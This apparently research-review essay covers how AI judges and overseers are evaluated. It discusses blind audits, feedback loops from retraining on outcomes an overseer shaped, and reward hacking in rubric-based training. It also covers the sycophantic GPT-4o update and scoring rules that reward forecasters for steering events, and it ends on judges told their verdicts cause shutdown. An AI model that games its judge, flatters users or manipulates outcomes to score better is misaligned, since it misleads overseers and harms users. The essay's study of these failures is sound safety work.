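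Glickman and Sharot's results suggest that rating each case before seeing the AI's answer is not enough if the reviewer then sees that answer before moving on to the next case. It would be better to collect all the unaided ratings before revealing any verdicts, and better still to have people who don't work with the overseer score it. For example, *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had a panel of three people rate 50 AI responses without knowing which model had written them or how the AI judges had scored them.

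Reviewers also need to see the case as it was before anyone acted on the verdict. An engineer who receives the repaired version of a flagged code change can guess the verdict from the repair.

To save time, many teams audit only the cases where the reviewer and the overseer disagree, so they miss the mistakes the two share. The release gate raised 90 false alarms and missed 20 faults, for a total of 110 mistakes. The engineer who copied 40% of its verdicts disagreed with 66 of these mistakes and agreed with the other 44. An audit of the disagreements would find only the 66, so the gate's measured error rate would be 6.6% instead of 11%.

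To find the rest, auditors who haven't seen either label should also check a random sample of the agreements, as they would with unflagged cases. The gate and the engineer agreed on 934 changes. If the auditors read one in five of these, they should find about nine mistakes, which suggests about 45 in all.

Blind ratings can still be wrong. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three specialists, using the same guidelines and transcripts, often disagreed about which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful, so the AI's measured accuracy depended on which specialist's judgment was used. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, accepts that hiding AI scores from experts prevents the scores from influencing them, but objects that it leaves them without support. Dietz proposes that experts decide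 what information a good answer must contain and that an AI then looks for it. Humans would still set the standard, but someone would have to check whether the AI finds the information correctly.

### Would reviewers judge better with the AI's reasons?

Hiding the verdict could also make reviewers less accurate, because the AI may have noticed something they missed. There is good evidence that AI advice can help. The Radiological Society of North America reported that 12 radiologists who read mammograms from 150 women detected cancer more accurately with AI support than without it. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes a study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate towards that of breast specialists. Even the misleading cue in Brown and colleagues' experiments corrected some wrong verdicts, about a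 third of them because the judge investigated better.

These results measure how well people and AI systems decide together, not how accurate the AI is. Suppose an AI is right in 95% of cases and a reviewer working alone is right in 80%. If the reviewer can't tell which verdicts are wrong, they do best by copying them all, which makes the decisions 95% accurate. But if the AI is then scored against those decisions, it will appear to be 100% accurate. An AI that was right only 60% of the time would also appear to be 100% accurate if the reviewer copied all its verdicts.

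A hospital can score the AI independently and still use its advice by recording two decisions for each case. The reviewer first gives an unaided rating, which is used to score the AI, then reads the AI's verdict and reasons before making the decision that guides treatment. To find out whether the AI improved the decision, the hospital can compare both decisions with evidence that neither influenced, such as the biopsies and three-year follow-up in the mammography study. Hiding the verdicts from everyone would also keep the ratings independent, but patients would lose any benefit from the advice.

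The unaided rating will sometimes count against the AI unfairly, because the reviewer missed a problem that the AI correctly identified. A fresh reviewer could settle such disagreements by reading the arguments on both sides without knowing which came from the AI. Hiding the source keeps the AI's authority from swaying the reviewer, but persuasive writing still can, so a direct test is better where one exists. If an AI code reviewer warns that a function crashes on empty input, an engineer can run it on empty input.

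## What happens when an overseer is retrained on outcomes it shaped?

Teams often retrain an overseer when its accuracy slips, using the outcomes recorded since the last version went live. If the overseer's verdicts helped cause those outcomes, the new version learns partly from the effects of the old one.

Suppose an overseer predicts what share of a company's AI coding tasks will fail next month, and managers assign fewer engineers to help when they expect more failures. Without a prediction, 20% of tasks would fail, and each percentage point in the prediction adds half a percentage point to the failure rate. The first version predicts 0%, and 20% of tasks fail. After retraining on that result, the overseer predicts 20%, which pushes the failure rate to 30%. The next version predicts 30%, and 35% of tasks fail. With more retraining, both the prediction and the failure rate approach 40%.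 At that point the prediction matches the failure rate it produces, so retraining no longer changes it, even though tasks fail twice as often as they would without a prediction.

A team that looked only at the latest records would find nothing wrong with this version. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such end points to echo chambers, because data that a model helped produce won't contradict it.

### Stable models and optimal models

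Both of them were among the four authors of the paper that founded the theory of such loops, *Performative Prediction* by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020). The theory needs four symbols:

- θ is the model in use. It is usually a long list of numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, but in the example it is just the predicted failure rate.
- z is one case and its outcome. In the example, z is 1 if a task fails and 0 if it succeeds.
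- ℓ(z; θ) is the loss, the penalty that model θ receives on case z. The example uses squared error, (z − θ)².
- D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results from using model θ. In the example, the share of failures in D(θ) is 0.2 + 0.5θ.

The function that takes each model to its distribution is called the distribution map. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the cases that its own use produces:

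PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

The model appears twice in this formula because it determines both the predictions and the cases.

A model θ* is performatively stable if it has the lowest average loss of any model on D(θ*), the cases that θ* produces. Retraining it on those cases returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the cases that it would itself produce.

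In the example, if a share m of tasks fails, the average squared error is m(1 − θ)² + (1 − m)θ², which simplifies to m − 2mθ + θ². Substituting m = 0.2 + 0.5θ gives PR(θ) = 0.2 + 0.1θ, so the error rises with the prediction.

| Prediction | Failure rate that follows | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (optimal) | 20% | 0.20 |
| 20% (the rate without predictions) | 30% | 0.22 |
| 40% (stable) | 40% | 0.24 |

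The optimal prediction is 0%, although it is wrong about a fifth of the tasks. It has the lowest error because it keeps failures rare, and rare events are easier to predict. But if 30% of tasks failed without a prediction, PR(θ) would be 0.3 − 0.1θ, and the optimal prediction would be 100%. The failure rate would then be 80%, compared with 60% for the stable model. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error, so an optimal model can be the best or the worst one for the company.

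In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, an event has a 70% chance in one kind of case and a 30% chance in another before predictions have any effect. Each prediction then moves the true chance away from 50% by a fifth of the prediction's own distance from 50%. The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, and both are correct. The optimal model predicts about 83% and 17%, while the true chances are about 77% and 23%. Its predictions are too extreme, but its average error is lower because they make the outcomes more certain.

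Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to predict well. Learning means fitting the current data, and steering means changing the data so that they are easier to predict. Suppose the company has reached the stable prediction of 40% and considers switching to 0%. On current records, where 40% of tasks fail, a prediction of 0% has an error of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the stable model. Its error would fall to 0.20 only after the switch. Retraining fits the model to the current data, so it would never produce a prediction of 0%.

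This makes stability much easier to check than optimality, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field. A team can check stability by retraining on current data and seeing whether the model changes, but to check optimality it would need to know what data every other possible model would produce.

### When retraining settles down

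Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if three numbers satisfy a condition.

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the cases shift when the model changes. If two models differ by d, the distributions they produce differ by at most εd. For yes-or-no outcomes like these, the difference between two distributions is the difference between their failure rates, so ε is 0.5 in the example. (The general measure is the earth mover's distance: how much probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it moves.)
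- Smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the model or the case changes.
- Strong convexity, γ, is a minimum curvature. Plotted against θ, the loss must form a bowl that curves upwards at least this much everywhere.

The condition is ε < γ/β. If two models differ by d, the data they produce differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the average loss on the two sets of data differ by at most βεd. When the loss is bowl-shaped with curvature γ, a change of that size moves its lowest point by at most βεd/γ. Retraining each model on the data it produced therefore gives two models that differ by at most εβ/γ times d. If that factor is below 1, each round of retraining brings all possible models closer together, and they converge to the stable one.

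For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. In the example the factor is 0.5, and the distance from 40% halves each round, from 40 percentage points to 20, 10 and 5.

If any of the conditions is dropped, retraining can fail to settle on one model. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is a straight line instead of a bowl. The best model is then always at one end of the permitted range, and a tiny shift in the data can move it to the other end. Retraining in this example jumps between the two ends forever, however weakly the data respond to the model.

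When the outcome responds strongly to the forecast, the forecast that retraining settles on can also depend on the starting forecast. In the version of Merton's bank described earlier, forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% would each match the chance of failure they produce. A forecaster who starts at 45% and retrains on each result moves to 40%, then 30%, then 10%. One who starts at 55% moves to 60%, then 70%, then 90%, so the bank ends up nine times as likely to fail with the second forecaster as with the first.

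Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models are close together when people respond only weakly. The distance is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the case. In the coding example L is 1, so the limit is 50 percentage points, which is not very informative when the actual gap is 40. If ε were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the limit would be five points.

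### When predictions prevent failures

Now suppose the managers assign more engineers when the overseer predicts more failures, which lowers the failure rate by half the predicted figure. A prediction of 0% again leads to 20% failures. Retraining then gives predictions of 20%, 10%, 15% and 12.5%, which swing above and below the stable value of 13.3%. Whenever retraining lowers the prediction, the managers withdraw some engineers and failures rise again.

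| Prediction | Failure rate that follows | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.200 |
| 13.3% (stable) | 13.3% | 0.116 |
| 22.5% (optimal) | 8.75% | 0.099 |
| 40% | 0% | 0.160 |

A prediction of 40% would prevent every failure, but it has a larger error than the stable model's prediction. More than one task in eight fails under the stable model, though the company might prefer it if the extra engineers cost more than the failures. The company would have to compare those costs, because it can't identify the best policy from stability or the lowest error.

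If people respond more sharply, the swings don't die out. Suppose the overseer predicts the risk that a software release will cause an outage, and engineers ignore any prediction below 30%, leaving the true risk at 60%. As the prediction rises from 30% to 50%, they test harder and the risk falls steadily to 10%, where it stays for higher predictions. A prediction of about 39% would be correct, but retraining from 0% never reaches it. The prediction instead alternates between 60% and 10%, and is wrong by 50 percentage points each time.

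Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) prove a general result of this kind for medical risk scores in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. They assume that outcomes respond smoothly and that doctors always do more for patients with higher scores. Under these assumptions, exactly one score correctly predicts the risk after doctors have acted on it. If the response line has a slope of −1 or steeper at that point, repeated updating eventually makes the score alternate between two values, unless it starts at the correct one.

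One of their examples is a drug that raises the risk of emergency hospital admission. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that the risk is 30% for patients on the drug and 10% for everyone else. The first score predicts these risks correctly, and doctors take the high-risk patients off the drug, which lowers their risk to 10%. A team then fits a new score to each patient's original prescriptions and later admissions. Patients who were on the drug when doctors first scored them are now admitted no more often than the others, so the new score assigns the drug no added risk. If it replaces the old score, doctors leave the next group of patients on the drug, and 30% of them need emergency admission.

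Both scores are accurate, but they estimate different things. The first estimates the chance of admission given a patient's records, P(Y | X). The second estimates that chance when doctors are acting on the first score, which Liley and colleagues write as P(Y | X, do[ρ₀(X)]), where ρ₀ is the first score. If the second score replaces the first, doctors stop acting on the first, so the condition under which the second was accurate no longer holds. A health authority would make the same mistake if it saw little influenza in a vaccinated population and concluded that vaccination was unnecessary.

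Liley and colleagues also show that a better method of fitting scores can lead to worse measured performance once doctors act on the scores. A hospital that compares measured performance may therefore keep its older, cruder score.

One option is to keep the old score and add the new one to it. Doctors would first act on the original score and take patients off the drug, then use the second score for the risk that remains. Both scores would keep the meaning they had when the team fitted them. In a simplified model with one adjustable risk factor, Liley and colleagues find that adding scores in this way can bring all patients towards the same level of risk, but can also make the scores vary chaotically. This approach may also be expensive, since each new score adds another round of treatment. They also suggest modelling the effect of treatment explicitly or leaving a random group of patients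 unscored.

### What old versions can reveal

Keeping records from earlier versions can expose a loop. In the self-fulfilling example, 30% of tasks failed when the overseer predicted 20%, and 35% failed when it predicted 30%. These two results are enough to draw the response line, on which each extra point of prediction adds half a point of failure and the failure rate without a prediction is 20%. A team that keeps only last month's data can't calculate either number. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, data from a single deployed model generally can't separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the features that led to it.

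The calculation assumes that nothing else changed between versions. If the tasks also became harder in the second month, the prediction did not cause all of the rise in failures.

The basic theory assumes that people have fully adjusted to each version before the team retrains it. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe later work in which only part of the population reacts at each step. A slow reaction can stop the swings. In the outage example, suppose only half of the engineering teams react to each new version, while the risk of the other teams' releases stays at the previous average. The predictions then go from 60% to 35%, then 41%, then 37%, and settle at about 39%. In the self-fulfilling example, a slow reaction only delays the rise to 40%.

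Most AI overseers are neural networks, whose loss is not a convex (bowl-shaped) function of their weights, so the 2020 theorem doesn't cover them. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the theory by assuming that the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its weights. This assumption is also more realistic, since users see an overseer's predictions but not its weights.

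Nobody knows how much people change their behavior in response to most real overseers. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on a simulation in which loan applicants changed their financial details to improve their credit scores. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, most later experiments also combine real data with invented behavior by the people being scored. The theory shows what can happen under retraining, but we have little evidence of how often it happens.

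### Judges that train the system they grade

An AI judge can create a feedback loop without being retrained if the system it grades changes in response to its scores. The cases the judge sees then shift, possibly towards the kind it gets wrong.

The clearest evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce responses that earn a high reward. For open-ended questions, the reward often comes from an AI judge that checks each response against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model this way on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). They then compared each judge's verdicts with those of three frontier models from different companies.

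Before training, the weak judge agreed with the majority of this panel on 83% of the medical criteria. During training, the scores it gave kept rising while the panel's levelled off. Among the criteria that the weak judge had newly marked as met since the previous check, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the stronger judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge's agreement rate before training was therefore a poor guide to how it would perform on the responses that its scores encouraged.

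Quality declined even with the stronger judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without one. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. A better judge would have applied the rubrics more accurately, but they would still have been incomplete.

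*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces a similar decline to how rubric points are added up. Suppose a rubric gives ten points for telling a patient to call an ambulance and two points for each useful reminder. An answer that doesn't mention the ambulance can recover those ten points with five reminders. In the study, training on medical rubrics raised a model's score on the type of criteria it was trained on from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for the case.

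Shortening the answers by 42% did not restore the second score, so length was not the main cause. Grouping the same criteria so that an answer earned points only if it met every criterion in a group recovered about a third of the loss. The researchers also found that they could spot the problem before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

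Training on a judge's scores doesn't always make answers worse. When models in the same study were trained for creative writing, two AI judges working without a rubric preferred the trained model almost every time. On science questions, one judge strongly preferred the trained model and the other strongly preferred the untrained one.

AI models also provided the independent scores in all these comparisons, although the physicians' criteria came from people. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem by introducing a known bias, a bonus added to the judge's score whenever a response had an irrelevant feature such as self-praise. They also tracked the score without the bonus. In six of eight settings, the model learned to earn the bonus while the score without it stalled or fell.

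The damage varied with the planted bias. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. When training included a bonus for self-praise, the model scored only 36.1. With a bonus for certain words, it scored 44.4, still slightly better than the untrained model. In the two settings where the model never exploited the bonus, the rewarded feature was probably too rare for it to discover.

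A remedy can also look successful because it stops the model from learning much. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model restored the physicians' score only when the model had stopped learning. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore tracks the training reward as well as a stronger judge's verdicts, to check that a remedy has not merely slowed training.

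### Choosing a prompt by its score

Choosing prompts by score can do the same damage, as with the AI scribe whose judge overlooked a missing emergency instruction. Suppose the scribe's notes average 8.6 out of 10 with one prompt and 8.9 with another, but the first prompt keeps such instructions in 95% of notes and the second in 80%. The team chooses the second prompt, and a larger test with the same judge would favor it again because the judge would still overlook the missing instructions.

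Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested a prompt designed to stop clinical models from giving confident answers without enough evidence. Unsafe overconfidence fell by 24.7 percentage points when scored by one AI judge, but by only 13.1 when scored by a judge from another model family. Correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3% overall, with almost no loss for GPT-5.5 and a drop of 58 points for Gemini. Control tests showed that the prompt had changed the models' behaviour, so the safety improvement was not just an artefact of the judging. But a team that chose the prompt by its safety score would not have seen the drop in correct diagnoses.

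### User approval and the GPT-4o update

People's verdicts can have the same effect. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two points at which user approval influenced a model update. During training, the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before release, it gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response. The user trial therefore checked whether people liked a model that had been trained partly to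 please them.

OpenAI's account supports this reading, but not the claim that the ratings alone caused the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have caused the sycophancy by weakening the main reward that had kept it in check. The company thought the user ratings had probably amplified the shift, but it did not publish a test that removed one change at a time.

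The company's other evaluations didn't rely on user approval and also generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might help if people come to regret following flattering advice, but long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval. Atlassian's comment filter, which learns from whether engineers edited a line, carries a similar risk of favouring comments that are easy to accept.

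### Why the judge can't be the only witness

Abou Mrad and colleagues cite several of these studies to argue that, in clinical AI, a judge that guides a change must not supply the only evidence that the change worked. This rule applies when the judge's verdict is enough to bring about the change, even if a person carries it out. If a clinician reads the case and decides what to fix, the clinician is directing the change, but the rule still applies if the judge's scores determined which cases the clinician saw.

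The rule is needed because a judge may agree with clinicians on 95% of the old system's notes, and the team may then select a new system whose failures mostly resemble the 5% on which they disagreed. Adding judges from other model families doesn't solve this, because different models can make the same errors.

Abou Mrad and colleagues propose comparing the new version with the one it would replace, on cases that nobody used during development. The assessors should have had no part in building the judge or choosing the new version, and should not know which version produced each output or how the judge scored it. The team should decide in advance what result would justify the change, and should check separately for harm to particular groups of patients. Abou Mrad and colleagues want a trial in the clinic for far-reaching changes that are hard to undo, but say a blind comparison and a monitored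 release may be enough for minor changes that are easy to reverse.

The rule allows training on a judge's scores. Abou Mrad and colleagues mention several clinical models trained this way that improved on benchmarks, and in two reports clinicians rated the outputs blind. But they found no prospective clinical study that compared training on a judge's labels with training on clinicians' labels and measured the results independently of the judge.

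Even a sealed set of cases stops being independent once the team uses its results to decide what to do next. Suppose a team tests ten versions of a scribe on the same 200 sealed cases and releases the one with the highest share of acceptable notes. If each version writes acceptable notes 90% of the time and their failures are unrelated, the released version will score about 93% on average by luck alone. On a new set of cases, it would average about 90%.

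## Does rewarding accuracy give a forecaster a reason to steer events?

Rewarding accuracy gives a forecaster a reason to steer events whenever its forecasts can influence them, because forecasts of predictable events score better. The overseers described so far influenced their own scores as a side effect of how people used them. A forecaster that maximised its score would influence it systematically. Whether an AI system becomes that kind of forecaster depends largely on how its developers train and select it.

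### Why honest forecasts normally pay

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their highest expected score when they report honest probabilities, provided forecasts do not affect events. The best-known example is the Brier score, also called the quadratic score, which penalises squared error. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, the penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. The penalty for a forecast of 30% is therefore 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't.

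Suppose the true probability is q. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the forecaster's error, which is zero only for an honest report, p = q. The second term is the event's unpredictability. It is largest, at 0.25, when the event has a 50% chance of happening, and it shrinks to zero as the event becomes certain or impossible. A weather forecaster can't change the second term, so they can minimise the penalty only by reporting honestly.

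Some common measures give a forecaster no reason to report the probability it actually believes. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn against ranking AI forecasters by plain accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%. Under that measure, a forecast of 51% scores the same as one of 99%.

### When the forecast moves the event

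Now suppose an AI system publishes the probability that a start-up will run out of money within a year. Investors read the forecast, and each extra percentage point makes failure 0.2 points more likely. A forecast of 30% would be exactly right, so 30% is the fixed point. The true probability after a forecast of p is

R(p) = 0.3 + 0.2(p − 0.3) = 0.24 + 0.2p.

Putting R(p) in place of q, the expected penalty becomes

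(p − R(p))² + R(p)(1 − R(p)) = p² − 2pR(p) + R(p) = 0.6p² − 0.28p + 0.24.

The expected penalty is lowest where its slope, 1.2p − 0.28, is zero, which gives p = 0.233. The best-scoring forecast is therefore 23.3%, although the true probability is then 28.7%. Its expected penalty is 0.207, compared with 0.210 for the honest forecast.

A small lie lowers the forecaster's penalty because a small error adds very little to it. If the forecaster reports 29% instead of 30%, the report is 0.8 points below the truth, which adds 0.00006 to the penalty. But the lower report also makes failure 0.2 points less likely and so slightly easier to predict, which subtracts 0.0008, about twelve times as much. As the report moves further from the fixed point, the penalty for the error grows faster than the reduction from easier prediction, and at 23.3% lowering the report further no longer reduces the total penalty.

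The size of the lie increases with the forecast's influence on the outcome. Throughout the next table, the fixed point is 30% and an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.210.

| Change in true probability per point of forecast | Best-scoring forecast | True probability after it | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 0.210 |
| 0.2 | 23.3% | 28.7% | 0.207 |
| 0.3 | 15% | 25.5% | 0.201 |
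| 0.4 | 0% | 18% | 0.180 |
| 0.6 | 0% | 12% | 0.120 |

At a strength of 0.4, R(p) = 0.18 + 0.4p and the expected penalty is 0.2p² + 0.04p + 0.18. The penalty rises with p, so the best forecast is a 0% chance that the start-up fails, even though the actual chance is then 18%.

In this example the forecaster makes failure less likely, which is good for the start-up. But the direction depends only on whether the fixed point is below or above 50%. If it were 70%, the best forecast at a strength of 0.2 would be 76.7%, and the true probability of failure would rise to 71.3%. The usual scoring rules all favour predictable outcomes in this way, and Hudson (2024) gives the worst case in *Joint Scoring Rules*: "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one".

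If forecasts are self-defeating, the same incentive leads the forecaster to exaggerate. Suppose each extra percentage point in the forecast makes failure 0.2 points less likely, because investors step in to help, and the fixed point is again 30%. The forecast with the best expected score is then 32.9%, while the true probability is 29.4%.

### How large the errors can be

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that such cases are typical. For any rule under which honesty is normally the single best policy, and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response under which another report scores better, even though the fixed point is unique. They also show that if the response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth ones, the best-scoring report has zero probability of being a fixed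 point strictly between 0 and 1. Honesty remains the best policy only by coincidence, such as when, under the Brier score, the fixed point is exactly 50% or the response line is flat at that point.

The size of the error depends on the scoring rule as well as on the forecaster's influence. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true probability is p. For a yes-or-no event, a best report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

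p − R(p) = R′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p).

Here R′ is how strongly the forecast influences the event, G′ is how fast an honest forecaster's score improves as the event becomes more likely, and G″ measures how heavily the rule penalises a small misreport. Oesterheld and colleagues prove an upper bound of the same form for any number of outcomes.

For the Brier score, G′/G″ is p − 0.5, so the error is the strength times the report's distance from 50%. In the start-up example, this is 0.2 × 26.7, or 5.3 percentage points. The error cannot exceed half the strength, or 10 points at a strength of 0.2 and 20 points at 0.4. Oesterheld and colleagues found that the error can reach this limit at a fixed point for any strength up to 0.5. Above 0.5, the largest possible error shrinks as the strength increases, because the event increasingly follows the forecast.

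The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models to predict text, has the same weakness. The best-scoring forecast for the start-up under that rule would be 24.8%, while the true probability would be 29.0%.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes under the quadratic rule. They drew 1,000 random responses and found the best-scoring report for 948 of them, giving up on each of the others after two minutes. The distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities averaged 0.10 and was above 0.138 in a quarter of the runs. Distance here is the square root of the summed squared differences, so 0.10 could mean that the forecaster overstates one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understates another's by seven.

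These errors are large, but the simulated forecasts were also very influential. The study's regression figures imply an average strength of influence of about 0.56, and few public forecasts are likely to move events that much. The position of the fixed point affected the error even more than the strength did, so knowing how influential a forecaster is isn't enough to tell how far to trust it.

### A scoring rule that keeps errors small, at a price

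For yes-or-no events, we can make the errors as small as we like. The formula implies that this requires a rule with a small G′/G″ everywhere. For an exponential rule, G(p) = e^(Kp), that ratio is 1/K, so at a strength of 0.2, setting K to 20 limits the error to one percentage point. The start-up forecaster would then report 31.25%, and the true probability would be 30.25%.

However, this rule makes the stakes very uneven. The penalty for a given misreport is proportional to e^(Kp), so with K = 20 it is about 22,000 times as large when the true probability is 75% as when it is 25%. An AI model trained on such scores would learn a lot about likely events and almost nothing about unlikely ones. If the strength were 0.4, the same accuracy would need K = 40, and the ratio would be nearly 500 million.

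Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any scoring rule that guarantees small errors must have uneven stakes, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks or the forecaster's influence increases.

An exponential rule also favours one fixed point over the others when there are several. For the version of Merton's bank described earlier, the self-fulfilling forecasts of 10% and 90% get the same Brier score, but a rule that gives higher scores as p rises gives the highest score to 90%, which ruins the bank. The mirror-image rule would favour 10%. Whoever chooses the rule therefore has to know which outcome is better, although a proper scoring rule is normally useful because it doesn't require that.

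Even this remedy fails when there are three or more outcomes. For any given strength of influence, every proper scoring rule allows errors up to at least a certain size, which for weak influence is roughly proportional to the strength. Roughly speaking, the probability of a single event can only go up or down, and a steep enough rule penalizes misreporting heavily in both directions. A forecast over three outcomes can shift in many directions, and no rule is steep enough in all of them. Many practical forecasts involve three or more outcomes, such as which of five suppliers will deliver first.

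### Would an AI system learn to steer?

A scoring rule that rewards steering doesn't by itself produce a forecaster that steers. The main reason to doubt that it will is how developers train neural networks. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly adjusts the model's weights in the direction that would have reduced the penalty on its training examples. If those examples are past events, no forecast can change how they turned out, so training doesn't reward the model for influencing outcomes.

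This argument partly holds even for a model that learns from events its own forecasts affected. Suppose the start-up forecaster currently publishes 23.3%, and 28.7% of the start-ups fail. Each gradient step takes the outcomes as given, as in the repeated retraining described earlier, so the forecast rises to the fixed point of 30%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that gradient training leads to fixed points in this way under suitable conditions.

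Training by trial and error produces a different forecaster. Suppose the system publishes various forecasts, records the average score that follows each one, and shifts towards those that scored best. It will settle on 23.3%, because the average score after a forecast includes the effect of the forecast on the event. Policy gradients and Q-learning, two standard methods of reinforcement learning, can work this way. The training method can therefore determine whether a forecaster is honest or steers events, even when the scoring rule and the start-ups are the same.

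Researchers already use reinforcement learning to train AI forecasters. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has improved language models' forecasts and calls for much more of it. But the training questions mostly concern events that have already happened, and even reinforcement learning can't reward a forecaster for influencing those. It could reward influence only if people saw the training forecasts and acted on them before the outcome was known.

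Hudson lists four ways steering could still arise. A model might search internally for the forecast it expects to score best. Developers or markets might select the models with the best records. A model trained only on historical data might generalise badly once its forecasts start to affect events. Or developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradient descent.

The third route is hard to rule out by testing on past events. One model might have learned to report the true probability, and another to give whatever forecast will score best. On past events, both models give the same forecasts and so earn the same scores. They differ only when a forecast can influence the event, and by then people are already relying on the forecasts.

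Selection among models is easier to quantify. Suppose a company serves different customers with an honest model and a steering one, and will keep whichever has the lower average penalty. At a steering strength of 0.2, steering lowers the average penalty by only 0.003, and the company would need about 50,000 outcomes per model before this difference was twice its standard error. At a strength of 0.4, the difference is 0.03, and about 800 outcomes per model would be enough. Selection by score is therefore unlikely to select for weak steering, but it could easily select for strong steering.

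However, extreme forecasts from a top-ranked model don't prove that it steers events. Paleka and colleagues describe another explanation. A forecaster who assumes one result of a close election, and bases every other political forecast on it, has about an even chance of an outstanding score. An honest forecaster who allows for both results will rarely come first. A contest with many entrants therefore tends to reward overconfidence, even when nobody can influence the outcomes.

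### An experiment with hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested the selection route in very simple environments. In one, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so the best honest prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. The learner can therefore make a worse prediction now to get an easier task later.

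Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never made a bad prediction to get an easier task. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often made the bad prediction. The measure of error was the same, and only the way of choosing between learners had changed.

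In a second test, the researchers set learners to count only their immediate reward. This should remove any reason to shape the future, but it does not always prevent that behavior. In three of five runs, Q-learning still settled on the choice whose benefit came a round later. It tended to repeat its choices, so it associated the choice with the reward that the same choice had earned a round earlier.

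Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that predicts which articles readers will click. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner but also changed readers' interests more. Only learners with more than 60% accuracy showed this extra effect, which suggests that weak systems may look safe only because they are weak.

One remedy was to rotate the learners among copies of the environment, so that when one learner made the next round easier, another learner benefited. This nearly eliminated the behaviour in the two simple tests but did not work in the news simulation.

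The researchers built the opportunity to influence events into all three environments, so the results don't show how often such opportunities occur in practice. They do show that adding an outer round of selection, such as an automated search over model settings, can introduce steering to a training process that had none.

### Judges that know what their verdicts will do

Evidence on current AI systems is indirect. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges change their verdicts when told the consequences. Three judges each classified 1,520 AI responses as safe or unsafe. They judged each response once with a neutral prompt and once with each of three added warnings, for 18,240 judgments in all. The warnings were that low scores would lead to the assessed model being retrained, that low scores would lead to its permanent shutdown, and that high scores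 would lead to its release to millions of users.

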